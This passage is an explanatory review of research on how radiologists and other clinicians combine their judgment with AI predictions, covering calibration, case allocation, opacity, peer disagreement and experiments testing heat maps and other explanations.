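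Martin returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and a second measure, *calibration*, or how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 85% of the time is poorly calibrated. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with similar calibration, and better calibrated radiologists gained more than others with similar accuracy. The calibration result is consistent with Zonca and colleagues' finding that more overconfident people discount advice more.

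Martin's effects are small, though. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more in accuracy. In Martin's checks, the result isn't statistically significant among a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's, or with another standard measure of calibration. A hospital couldn't use the result to choose who should get the tool.

Whether an AI prediction improves a radiologist's reading depends far more on the quality of that prediction than on the traits of the radiologist. Yu and colleagues found that the AI improved readings by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average. Errors of more than 80 points were rare, but they made readings worse by 17 points. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, but they couldn't reliably tell which predictions to ignore.

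### Mistake or reasonable caution

Radiologists neglect the AI only if it deserved more weight than they gave it, and that depends partly on the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' view with the average view of the other participants, the AI dropped from the 78th percentile of radiologists to between the 43rd and the 48th. This alternative standard disadvantages the AI, because it counts any error that the participants share as correct, but the result still makes the AI's superiority less certain. Even by this standard, the best combination of AI and radiologist beat more than 60% of the radiologists, so the AI's predictions were worth using.

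The radiologists also lacked information they needed to weigh the AI correctly. They knew its overall accuracy and that it used only the X-ray. They didn't know how often it was right in cases that looked to them like the one they were reading, which they couldn't work out from its overall accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly, or reasoned well but from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

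*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues that when people don't know how reliable a source is, there is no single correct way to respond to it. The DGP, or data-generating process, is here whatever produces the AI's advice. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio, and different reasonable assumptions about the source give different ratios. On this view, a radiologist who discounts an unfamiliar tool isn't necessarily making an error.

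They tested how 377 members of the American public respond to such a source. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then told them whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. The AI was right about 76% of the time. The participants were right 62% of the time before its advice and 66% after it, and in 79% of the rounds they didn't change their answer at all.

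In the faces experiment, half the participants knew the AI's accuracy, including how often it was right about people over 21 and people under 21. The other half knew nothing about the AI. Both groups responded to its advice in much the same way, as Zonca and colleagues' participants had. One reason in the faces experiment may be that the uninformed group's guess about the AI's accuracy was already about right. They guessed that it was right 67% of the time, and those who had seen the figures later put it at 68%.

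So people probably don't underuse a tool because they don't know its overall accuracy. They might still underuse it because they don't know how it does on the cases they find hard, since even the informed participants had no way of knowing this about the AI. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need this more specific information, but they didn't test the idea.

Their results also raise a problem for the formula with b and d. When participants were almost sure that a person was under 21 and the AI disagreed, their average probability that the person was over 21 rose from 2.5% to 32%. Bayes' rule, treating the AI as independent, would have raised it only to about 7%. When they started between 40% and 50% and the AI said the person was over 21, they moved up by about 8 points, whereas Bayes' rule would have moved someone at 45% up by 24. No single value of b describes both results,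 because participants gave the AI too much weight when they were almost sure and too little when they were unsure.

A different rule describes these people better. They keep their answer if it already agrees with the AI, and otherwise move it part of the way toward the nearest answer that would agree. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in their average responses, compared with 42% for a version of the formula. Some of the jump from near-certainty may reflect imprecise use of the slider, since someone who drags it to 2% may not mean odds of 49 to 1.

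When Kovach and colleagues reanalyzed the radiologists' data, they found signs of the same pattern in cases where the AI's prediction was fairly clear. The evidence is only suggestive, and the AI had given the radiologists a percentage, which is easier to weigh than just "more likely". But if radiologists do behave this way, b = 0.26 is an average of very different responses and doesn't represent a fixed level of trust.

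Trust may also change with use. In one American hospital system, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings for pulmonary embolism, but only 12% by the second year (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*). The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had far less time to become familiar with CheXpert.

### Information the AI doesn't have

Radiologists have the clearest reason to overrule an AI when they have information it didn't receive. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one, even if the image is the same. In a study by Anichini and colleagues, a French trainee used the same kind of evidence to reject an AI's label of tuberculosis.

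In the pneumonia example, the radiologist started at 20% and should have reached 33% after allowing for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. Suppose the 20% was based on the image alone, and the notes then show no fever and no cough, a history that is four times as common in patients without pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia fall from 0.5 to 0.125, a probability of 11%, and the radiologist is right to overrule the AI. The history also overlaps much less with the AI's evidence than a second look at the X-ray would, because it comes from outside the image.

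A radiologist who relies only on the image has less reason to overrule the AI. The AI used the same image and, by the specialists' standard, did better than most participants, even when they also had the patient's history.

In the experiment, having the patient's history reduced radiologists' average error by only 4%. The specialists who set the standard had read the same history, which would tend to favor radiologists who had it too. But none of the patients had earlier X-rays, and comparison with older images was the most common reason the Scottish reviewers gave for dismissing an AI flag. The experiment may therefore understate how much radiologists know that an AI doesn't.

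Having the patient's history didn't help the radiologists use the AI better. Those who had both did about as well as expected from the separate effects of each. The history also didn't move their probabilities further from the AI's on average, which it might have done if radiologists often used it as a reason to disagree.

### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists can't combine the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues modeled using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing, and repeated the calculation for different costs of a missed diagnosis.

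For airspace opacity, the AI should handle nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the cases, up to 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. This is because the AI did best by itself when it was confident that a finding was absent. Radiologists who saw a confident prediction improved, but not enough to match the AI. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than it did, and better still without its prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division of cases would reduce errors and save $4.90 of the $10 per case.

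If radiologists weighed the AI's predictions correctly, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist with the AI would rise sharply once a miss cost more than $100. So the argument for having radiologists and the AI work separately depends on the weighting errors being hard to fix.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued more broadly for separating the roles of AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three ways they propose to divide the work. In the first, the AI prepares background from the patient's records, then the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan, then the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. The third, *case allocation*, sends some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and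 the rest to both. For example, an AI might clear normal scans and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

In an editorial excerpted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar and Topol argue that merging the two readings can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising approach. He worked on both the editorial and the experiment, so the editorial isn't independent support for the experiment's conclusion. He also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI. He and Topol call for hospitals to test their models in pilot programs before relying on them.

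One difficulty is that sending a case to a radiologist reveals something about the AI's prediction. If the AI clears half of all scans and almost none of those patients have the finding, the finding is about twice as common in the remaining scans. A radiologist who knows this should be more suspicious of every scan, and one who knows that the AI classified a scan as abnormal must again decide how much weight to give that prediction. The radiologists in the experiment read unselected cases, so their accuracy might be different on cases selected by the AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that allocation could change what radiologists expect of a case, but leave the problem to later work.

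The calculation also covers only one finding at a time, while a real scan has to be checked for several, and an AI that is confident about the lungs may be unsure about the heart. If the AI could settle 49% of cases for each of two unrelated findings, it could settle both in only 24% of scans, and a radiologist would still have to open the other 76%. With a dozen unrelated findings, a radiologist would have to open almost every scan. The drop would be less steep in practice because findings often occur together or are absent together, but the savings for a whole chest X-ray must still be smaller than the savings for airspace opacity alone.

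Dividing cases between AI and radiologists also means that neither can catch the other's mistakes. The Swedish panels could follow up scans flagged by only the AI or only one radiologist, but only because all the readers had seen the same scans. When an AI handles a case alone, nobody looks at the patient's history or can notice if the tool does worse on a new hospital's scanners. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates come from the hospital system whose scans researchers had used to develop CheXpert, where the tool is likely to perform best.

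The alternative is to teach radiologists to weigh the AI better. The experiment's training covered how the tool worked and how accurate it was, but not how its errors overlapped with the radiologists' own. A hospital with enough past cases could estimate this overlap. For instance, it could tell a radiologist what share of patients had pneumonia when the radiologist's estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test such training. They also caution that their conclusion may not extend to generative AI, which can describe its findings in words, whereas CheXpert gave the radiologists only a number.

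## What an expert cannot check when the AI gives no reasons

A radiologist can check a colleague's reason against the scan, but a bare percentage like CheXpert's is only as good as the tool's record.

### Two conflicts over the same nodule

Suppose a radiologist sees a small white circle on a chest CT and thinks it is a nodule. A colleague thinks it is a vessel in cross-section. The radiologist scrolls through the neighboring slices to see whether the circle continues, as a vessel would, or stops. Either way, they have settled the disagreement by checking the scan, so it hardly matters which of them is the better radiologist.

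Suppose instead that the second opinion comes from an AI tool, which puts the chance of a nodule at 10% without giving reasons. The score might be low because the circle resembles a vessel, because it is very small or because the image is blurred. The radiologist can still scroll through the slices, and if the circle stops abruptly, it probably isn't a vessel. But the low score may have come from something else, so the radiologist doesn't know whether to disregard it.

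An example with invented numbers shows how much a checkable reason can help. The radiologist thinks a nodule and a vessel are equally likely, and a second opinion is right 80% of the time, whether it comes from a colleague or the AI tool. If the radiologist can only follow that opinion, they will be wrong in 20% of such cases. If scrolling through the slices gives the right answer 95% of the time, a colleague whose remark prompts this check cuts the errors to 5%. The gain disappears if the radiologist had already scrolled through the slices, as most would have, so reasons help most when they point to something the expert hasn't considered.

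Experts don't always doubt a result that comes without reasons. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* suggests that opacity can also make a result seem more objective and reliable than it is. Experts are probably more likely to doubt the result when they have already reached a different conclusion, as the radiologists at Urbanside had.

### What the radiologist loses

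When the AI gives no reason, a radiologist can't easily tell why its reading differs from their own. One may have detected something the other missed, or both may have detected the same spot and interpreted it differently. They may also agree on how suspicious the spot is but use different thresholds for reporting it. The Los Angeles screening study suggests that the choice of threshold alone can create many conflicts. Looking at the scan again would do little to resolve those.

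The radiologist also can't easily recognize a familiar error. Users of a particular tool learn that scars or bits of bone set it off, but Dr. F at Urbanside could only guess that bone had triggered his two circles. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who can see that an AI recommended a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. In another version, she realizes the AI has wrongly linked the patient's condition to ethnicity. In both versions she knows what to investigate, which she wouldn't if she saw only the recommendation.

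An expert may also be unable to check what information the AI used. A patient's history is a good reason to overrule an AI that had only the image, but a much weaker one if the AI also had the patient's record. Even a system that lists its inputs can leave this unclear. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed clinicians a prototype for predicting when HIV treatment would fail. One clinician saw an entry for injection drug use and wanted to know when it was recorded. This problem is much easier to fix than the others, because a developer can list and date the inputs even if nobody can explain the calculation.

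Finally, the radiologist has to defend the report. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* points out that people expect medical professionals to be able to explain the reasoning behind a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct it afterwards. A radiologist who drops a nodule from the report because it follows a vessel can give that reason, but one who drops it because the AI gave it a low score can say only that the software is usually right. Lim and colleagues accept that this answer may sometimes adequately account for a decision, but it doesn't explain why the decision is better than the alternatives. A radiologist who overrules the AI can explain their own reading, but not what was wrong with the AI's.

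### Is the AI a peer?

Philosophers call a conflict between two people who are equally competent in some field *peer disagreement*. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, Grote and Berens applied the idea to medical AI in 2020 and asked how much weight a clinician should give an algorithm's diagnosis. On the *equal weight view*, each peer should count the other's opinion as much as their own, and so become less confident when they disagree. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a way to do this that amounts to averaging the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis. If a radiologist puts the chance of a nodule at 80% and the AI puts it at 10%, the average is 45%, but it doesn't reveal which of them made the mistake.

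Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that an AI cannot be a doctor's peer in a disagreement. Two doctors can challenge each other's reasons and perhaps change their minds, but an AI gives no reasons for its diagnosis, and nothing the doctor says in reply will change it. A conflict with an AI is therefore "not resolved but merely decided" for one side. The doctor can't simply ignore the AI's result, but can't show what is wrong with it either.

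To support this, Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies before explaining it. They say the first doctor must not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. They may be right about responsibility, but the colleague's opinion is still evidence. It is as likely to be correct as before the colleague died, and a doctor who ignored it would be taking a risk with the patient.

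Kempt and Nagel propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which another doctor must give a second opinion if the AI contradicts the first doctor. If the AI agrees, nothing more needs to happen. In the earlier example of screening 1,000 women, the radiologist and the tool would disagree on about 164 scans, so a second radiologist would read those instead of all 1,000. The simulation that used AI as the second reader in breast screening worked much the same way. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel's summary of their argument, warns that doctors might look at the AI's diagnosis first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

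The rule ensures that two doctors who can reason with each other share the decision, but it is less good at finding the error. The second doctor can't question the AI either, and may have the same blind spots as the first. In Warren and colleagues' study, for example, pairs of readers overruled some of the AI's correct flags. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers involving the patient instead, but notes that patients can't reasonably arbitrate between two authorities they aren't equipped to assess.

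The other half of the rule, that agreement needs no further justification, is also open to question. Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof is symmetrical. Norwegian screening records suggest that a radiologist and an AI can miss the same cancer, and under the rule nobody would take a second look at the scan.

### From missing reasons to doubt

The argument that opacity justifies doubt has four premises and a conclusion:

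1. A conflict is evidence that either the expert or the AI has made an error.
2. Reasons help the expert find the error.
3. Without reasons, the expert can only compare track records.
4. The expert often doesn't know the AI's track record in cases like this one.
5. It is therefore reasonable for experts to keep their own view.

The first premise holds for yes-or-no questions about what is on a scan, but not for every medical decision. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and neither has necessarily made an error.

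Even when someone has, the conflict isn't equally strong evidence against the expert and the AI. In the earlier screening example, when the AI flagged a scan the radiologist had cleared, the AI was nearly always wrong.

Whether reasons help find the error, as the second premise assumes, depends on what the reasons are. Lim and colleagues discuss an AI that recommends palliative care over chemotherapy largely because the patient plays badminton. Badminton might be a proxy for an active life, or the link might be an accident of the training data. The doctor knows that badminton influenced the recommendation, but not whether it is a good reason for it.

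A second AI could write a plausible medical justification for whatever the first recommended. Lim and colleagues compare this to hiring a skilled rhetorician who can defend any conclusion. They think explanations are useful mainly when they describe how the AI actually reached its result, since that process has at least proved accurate.

This requirement seems too strict, given the nodule example. A radiologist can check whether a circle follows a vessel no matter where the suggestion came from. Even if the colleague recognized the vessel at a glance and thought of the reason afterwards, the reason is no harder to check. The rhetorician is a bigger problem when the reasons are vague, such as a claim that the tissue looks malignant. Even true reasons can mislead if the system looks only for evidence on one side.

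The third premise is too strong, because an expert who gets no reasons can do more than compare track records. The chest radiologists at Urbanside re-examined the marked spot and compared it with older scans. Others can order another test or ask a colleague. The premise is closest to the truth when the expert has little else to examine, as when Dr. D had only one X-ray and an atlas.

Kempt and Nagel underrate track records when they call them a "global" argument that doesn't apply to a specific disagreement. If a tool has been right in 70% of similar conflicts, there is a 70% chance that it is right in this one, unless the expert knows something that makes this case different. Doctors reason this way whenever they interpret a laboratory test.

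The fourth premise, that experts often don't know the relevant track record, is usually true. A tool's overall accuracy is a poor substitute. If a radiologist is right 90% of the time and a tool is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the tool is right in only 68% of the cases where they disagree. Reliability also varies between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma cite Watson for Oncology, an AI system that was not equally reliable at a cancer center in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

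This ignorance comes from missing records, not from opacity. A hospital could learn how often an opaque tool was right by recording the cases where it conflicted with experts and how they turned out. Even a fully transparent tool could have no local track record when a hospital first adopts it. Better records would therefore weaken the case for doubt even if the tool stayed opaque.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all four premises are true. Radiologists seldom learn what happened to the patients they cleared, so they often don't know their own track record in such cases either. If not knowing the AI's record is a reason to doubt it, they have the same reason to doubt themselves. Besides keeping their view or giving in, they can also become less confident or look again.

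Lim and colleagues argue that a doctor faces a dilemma when her judgment conflicts with that of a highly accurate but opaque AI. If she keeps her own view, she knowingly chooses the option more likely to be wrong. If she defers, she acts against her own judgment without knowing why it might be mistaken, which they think can compromise her integrity. They draw on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that making people act against their convictions alienates them from their own actions.

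The first half of the dilemma applies only if the AI is more accurate than the doctor when they disagree, which its overall accuracy can't establish. The second half describes a real drawback, but mainly for the doctor, and a patient with a missed cancer would presumably want her to accept it. Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency is one benefit to weigh against others, such as the greater accuracy an opaque model might offer.

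Overall, the argument justifies giving an unexplained result less weight than a reason the expert has checked. It doesn't justify giving it no weight.

### Relying on a tool without reasons

Doctors already rely on many things they can't fully explain. *Survival prediction of glioblastoma patients* notes that medicine adopts treatments because studies show they are safe and effective, even if nobody fully understands how they work. Durán and Jongsma say that physicians likewise use MRI scanners responsibly without knowing everything about how they produce an image.

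Durán and Jongsma's defense of opaque AI is called *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a doctor has good reason to believe an AI's result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They draw on four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- tests against known solutions and real-world data
- checks on whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artifact of how someone built it
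- the record of past successes and failures in use
- the judgment of experts

None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can show that an AI is reliable. A heat map, for example, comes from a second procedure that is meant to show how the AI reached its result. The radiologist can't see whether that procedure works either, and may now have two opaque results instead of one. Durán and Jongsma still consider transparency useful evidence of reliability, but not sufficient.

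The comparison with drugs works best when studies test the choice a doctor has to make. A drug trial does this by comparing patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. Most accuracy studies of AI instead compare its results with a reference standard. To support deferring to an AI, a study would have to show what happens to patients when doctors follow it against their own judgment. The comparison with MRI is weaker still, because a scanner produces an image for the radiologist to interpret, not a competing diagnosis.

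Durán and Jongsma think that a doctor with good reason to believe a reliable AI's result must still consider the patient's wishes and the risks of treatment before deciding what to do. These considerations give the doctor many grounds for overruling a recommendation, but fewer for rejecting a reliable finding about what is on the scan.

Experts can't always give reasons either, which is a further objection to demanding them from an AI. Lim and colleagues describe experienced doctors who sense that a conclusion is right without being able to say why. At Urbanside, Dr. C called a woman back because of a gray oval, even though everything she could point to suggested it was harmless. If it is reasonable to take her intuition seriously, a lack of reasons isn't enough by itself to dismiss an AI's prediction.

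Kempt and Nagel would reply that doctors explain a diagnosis by citing evidence, not by describing what happened in their brains. That reply is fair when the doctor has evidence to cite. When the doctor has only a feeling, both the doctor's judgment and the AI's are opaque, and the better guide is how often each has been right.

### When clinicians say they want reasons

Recent interviews suggest some clinicians want an explanation mainly when the AI contradicts them. Between March and September 2025, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including four physicians. One participant said they might open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and they didn't, but probably wouldn't if they and the AI agreed. This participant had little interest in how much weight the AI gave each factor.

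Other clinicians wanted explanations to help them decide what to address first. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transportation, they would start with that. An explanation would be useful to this clinician even when the AI's prediction was unsurprising.

*Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) reports on December 2023 interviews with 13 physicians in Germany, four of them in radiology. The interviewees preferred to understand the AI's reasoning when its assessment differed from their own. An ear, nose and throat specialist said he would at first be skeptical of an AI that gave only a diagnosis completely different from his. One radiologist disagreed, saying that he didn't understand how an MRI scanner worked either and wouldn't need to understand an AI that was always correct. But no current tool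 is always correct, so a radiologist whose assessment conflicts with the tool's has to ask whether the tool is wrong.

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its results increases their trust. Seven of the 11 clinicians who also gave interviews preferred an alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the study behind the recommendation. Such a study can give clinicians a reason to believe that a treatment works, but it can't explain why the AI selected this patient for it.

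Some clinicians care more about proof that the tool works. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists in 2020 and 2021 about software meant to rule out heart disease. Ten said their trust would depend on the software's validity, much as Durán and Jongsma would recommend. But some said they would rely on it if it confirmed their intuition, and one would always overrule it if they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. A good validation study might not make much difference to that cardiologist when the software disagreed with them.

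None of these interviews shows that reasons lead to better decisions. The South Carolina clinicians looked at three prepared cases, the Atlanta clinicians responded to mock alerts, and the cardiologists discussed software they had not yet used. People can also want reasons for purposes that don't improve a diagnosis. One German internist said that if he concluded the AI was wrong, he would have to work out how to disprove it. An explanation might help him do that even if he was mistaken. Clinicians who read explanations only when they disagree with the AI would also miss those that might reveal an error they share with it.

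## Whether explanations and confidence scores help experts settle a conflict

The clinicians who wanted an AI's reasons mostly wanted them when it disagreed with them. If those cases are hard because the reasons are missing, experts who are given reasons should choose the correct reading more often. Several experiments have tested this by giving doctors AI advice with and without an explanation.

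### How software makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is a common method for producing heat maps. It works on a *convolutional network*, a widely used kind of image model, which turns a scan into a stack of coarse grids. Each grid tracks one visual pattern that the network learned in training, and each cell holds a number for how strongly that pattern appears in that place. The network computes its score for, say, pneumonia from all the grids together. Grad-CAM works back from the score in three steps:

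1. For each pattern, calculate how much the pneumonia score would rise if the pattern were slightly stronger, averaged over the grid. This is the pattern's weight.
2. In each cell, multiply the strength of every pattern by its weight and add up the results.
3. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and color it, with red for the highest totals.

Suppose there are only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over the left lung, their strengths are 3 and 1, so the total is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and the cell turns red. In a cell over a rib, their strengths are 0 and 4, so the total is −0.8 and the cell stays blank.

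Adding the patterns together into one score hides the reason for it. A total of 1.3 could come from a pattern that responds to fluid, one that responds to the edge of a metal marker, or both, and the patterns aren't labeled. The map shows which part of the image the score came from, but not what the network responded to there.

The grid is also coarse. ResNet-50, a popular network, ends with a 7 by 7 grid at its usual image size, so a small nodule may fill only part of one cell. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* says Grad-CAM can't tell benign nodules from malignant ones because its maps are this coarse. But a sharper map would only outline the nodule more exactly. The paper also concludes from the maps of 15 test cases that its model relies on medically relevant features, but a map of locations can't establish which features a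 model relies on.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe how doctors interpret maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI's prediction. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the AI responded to it, though it may have responded to something else, such as a surgical pen mark. A dermatologist who finds nothing there learns nothing about why the AI suspected cancer. The first case is more dangerous because the doctor attributes their own reason to the AI.

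Other kinds of explanation give an expert different things to check. A box around a spot also shows only its location. A comparison puts the patient's scan next to one with a known diagnosis, and the expert has to judge which similarities matter. A written rationale can name a feature the expert can look for, such as an irregular edge.

### Why more trust doesn't have to mean more accuracy

An explanation can make experts trust an AI more, or agree with it more often, without making them more accurate. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of its yes-or-no conflicts with an expert. An explanation makes the expert follow it more often, by *r* percentage points when it is right and by *w* points when it is wrong. Then:

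change in accuracy in conflicts = p × r − (1 − p) × w

If the explanation is merely persuasive, *r* and *w* are equal, and the change is (2p − 1) × r. Accuracy rises if the AI is right in more than half of the conflicts and falls if it is right in fewer. In a screening program where 1% of the conflicting flags are cancer, an explanation might lead reviewers to recall another 10% of the flagged women, whether or not they had cancer. That would find about one more cancer and add 99 false alarms per 1,000 flags. An explanation would help in such a program only if it exposed the AI's errors, so that experts followed the AI less often when it was wrong.

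Many studies measure only trust, and higher trust could be good or bad for patients. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Explanations were associated with higher trust in four of them and made little or no difference in two. The result of the seventh was unclear.

Chanda and colleagues measured trust, agreement and accuracy in the same 116 clinicians. Their tool checks a magnified photograph of a mole for named features, such as gray patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. It can then list the features and outline them on the image. This is a better explanation than a heat map because it names what the tool detected, and the diagnosis depends on those features. The clinicians diagnosed moles first without the tool, then with its diagnosis,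 then with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It had been 66.2% when the clinicians worked alone, so the AI's diagnosis helped them considerably even without an explanation. Adding the explanation raised their trust in the AI by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but the small gain in accuracy could be chance. The rise in agreement was statistically significant overall, but not for the cases where the AI was wrong, where the true change could be anything from a drop of 1 point to a rise of 11. These figures don't suggest that the explanations exposed the AI's errors. Every clinician saw the explained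 diagnoses last, so some of the extra trust may just reflect familiarity.

Even a good explanation may not settle a conflict. The researchers had asked the clinicians to pick the features behind their own diagnoses, and scored the overlap between lists from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same mole and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. A dermatologist who sees that the AI's reasons differ from their own therefore learns little, because a colleague's reasons would probably differ just as much.

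*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking experiment with 50 dermatologists, had a more favorable result. It found that accuracy improved with explainable AI. But the dermatologists had already diagnosed the same images with the unexplained AI, so seeing them a second time could account for some of the gain.

### Marks on chest X-rays

The group that ran the experiment with "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson" later tested whether it helps to mark the abnormality on the image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians written advice on chest X-rays, with or without an annotation marking the proposed condition. Annotations improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which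 was not statistically significant. The two gains are close, so the study is weak evidence that annotations help one group more than the other, and on the hardest case the annotation seemed to help radiologists a good deal too.

All the advice in this study was correct (*p* = 1 in the formula), so anything that made physicians follow it more often was bound to make them more accurate. The experiment shows that marking an abnormality helps people accept a true finding, but not whether the same mark would have led them to accept a false one.

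In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays, and participants could accept, modify or reject it. Half the participants saw *local* explanations, which concerned the particular image and consisted of a box around the region behind the advice. The other half saw *global* explanations, which described how the tool works in general. These showed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the proposed diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. Radiologists had made both kinds of explanation by hand.

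| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians shown boxes were clearly more accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians with either explanation were mistaken about three-quarters of the time, and the small difference could easily be chance. Physicians with boxes also took less time, about 19 seconds per case compared with 23, and were quicker to agree with the advice whether it was right or wrong. This is what one would expect if boxes mainly persuade. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether boxes made wrong advice more harmful than it would have been with no explanation.

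The boxes helped radiologists only when the simulated AI's reported confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only when it was high. Perhaps radiologists used the box to check a doubtful suggestion, while the other physicians took a precise box and a high percentage together as proof. This explanation is a guess, because the subgroups are small.

### A heat map that pointed outside the lungs

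*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed information on up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were as causes. The AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for some patients and a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

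About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, so here, unusually, the location alone was enough to show that something was wrong. The table shows the change from the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
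| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The true effect could be anywhere from a further loss of 3 points to a gain of 7, which would undo nearly two thirds of the damage. Still, regulators had hoped this safeguard would catch errors like this one, and it should have done better on an error this plain. Sarah Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the heat map represents as well as what it highlights. A doctor who takes the colors as a rough guide to where the disease is may not see a collarbone highlighted in red as a warning.

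These clinicians weren't radiologists, which leaves open whether a specialist would have caught the error.

### Heat maps that helped radiologists

The best evidence that specialists can use heat maps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. All the radiologists saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with the heat map and 79.1% without it.

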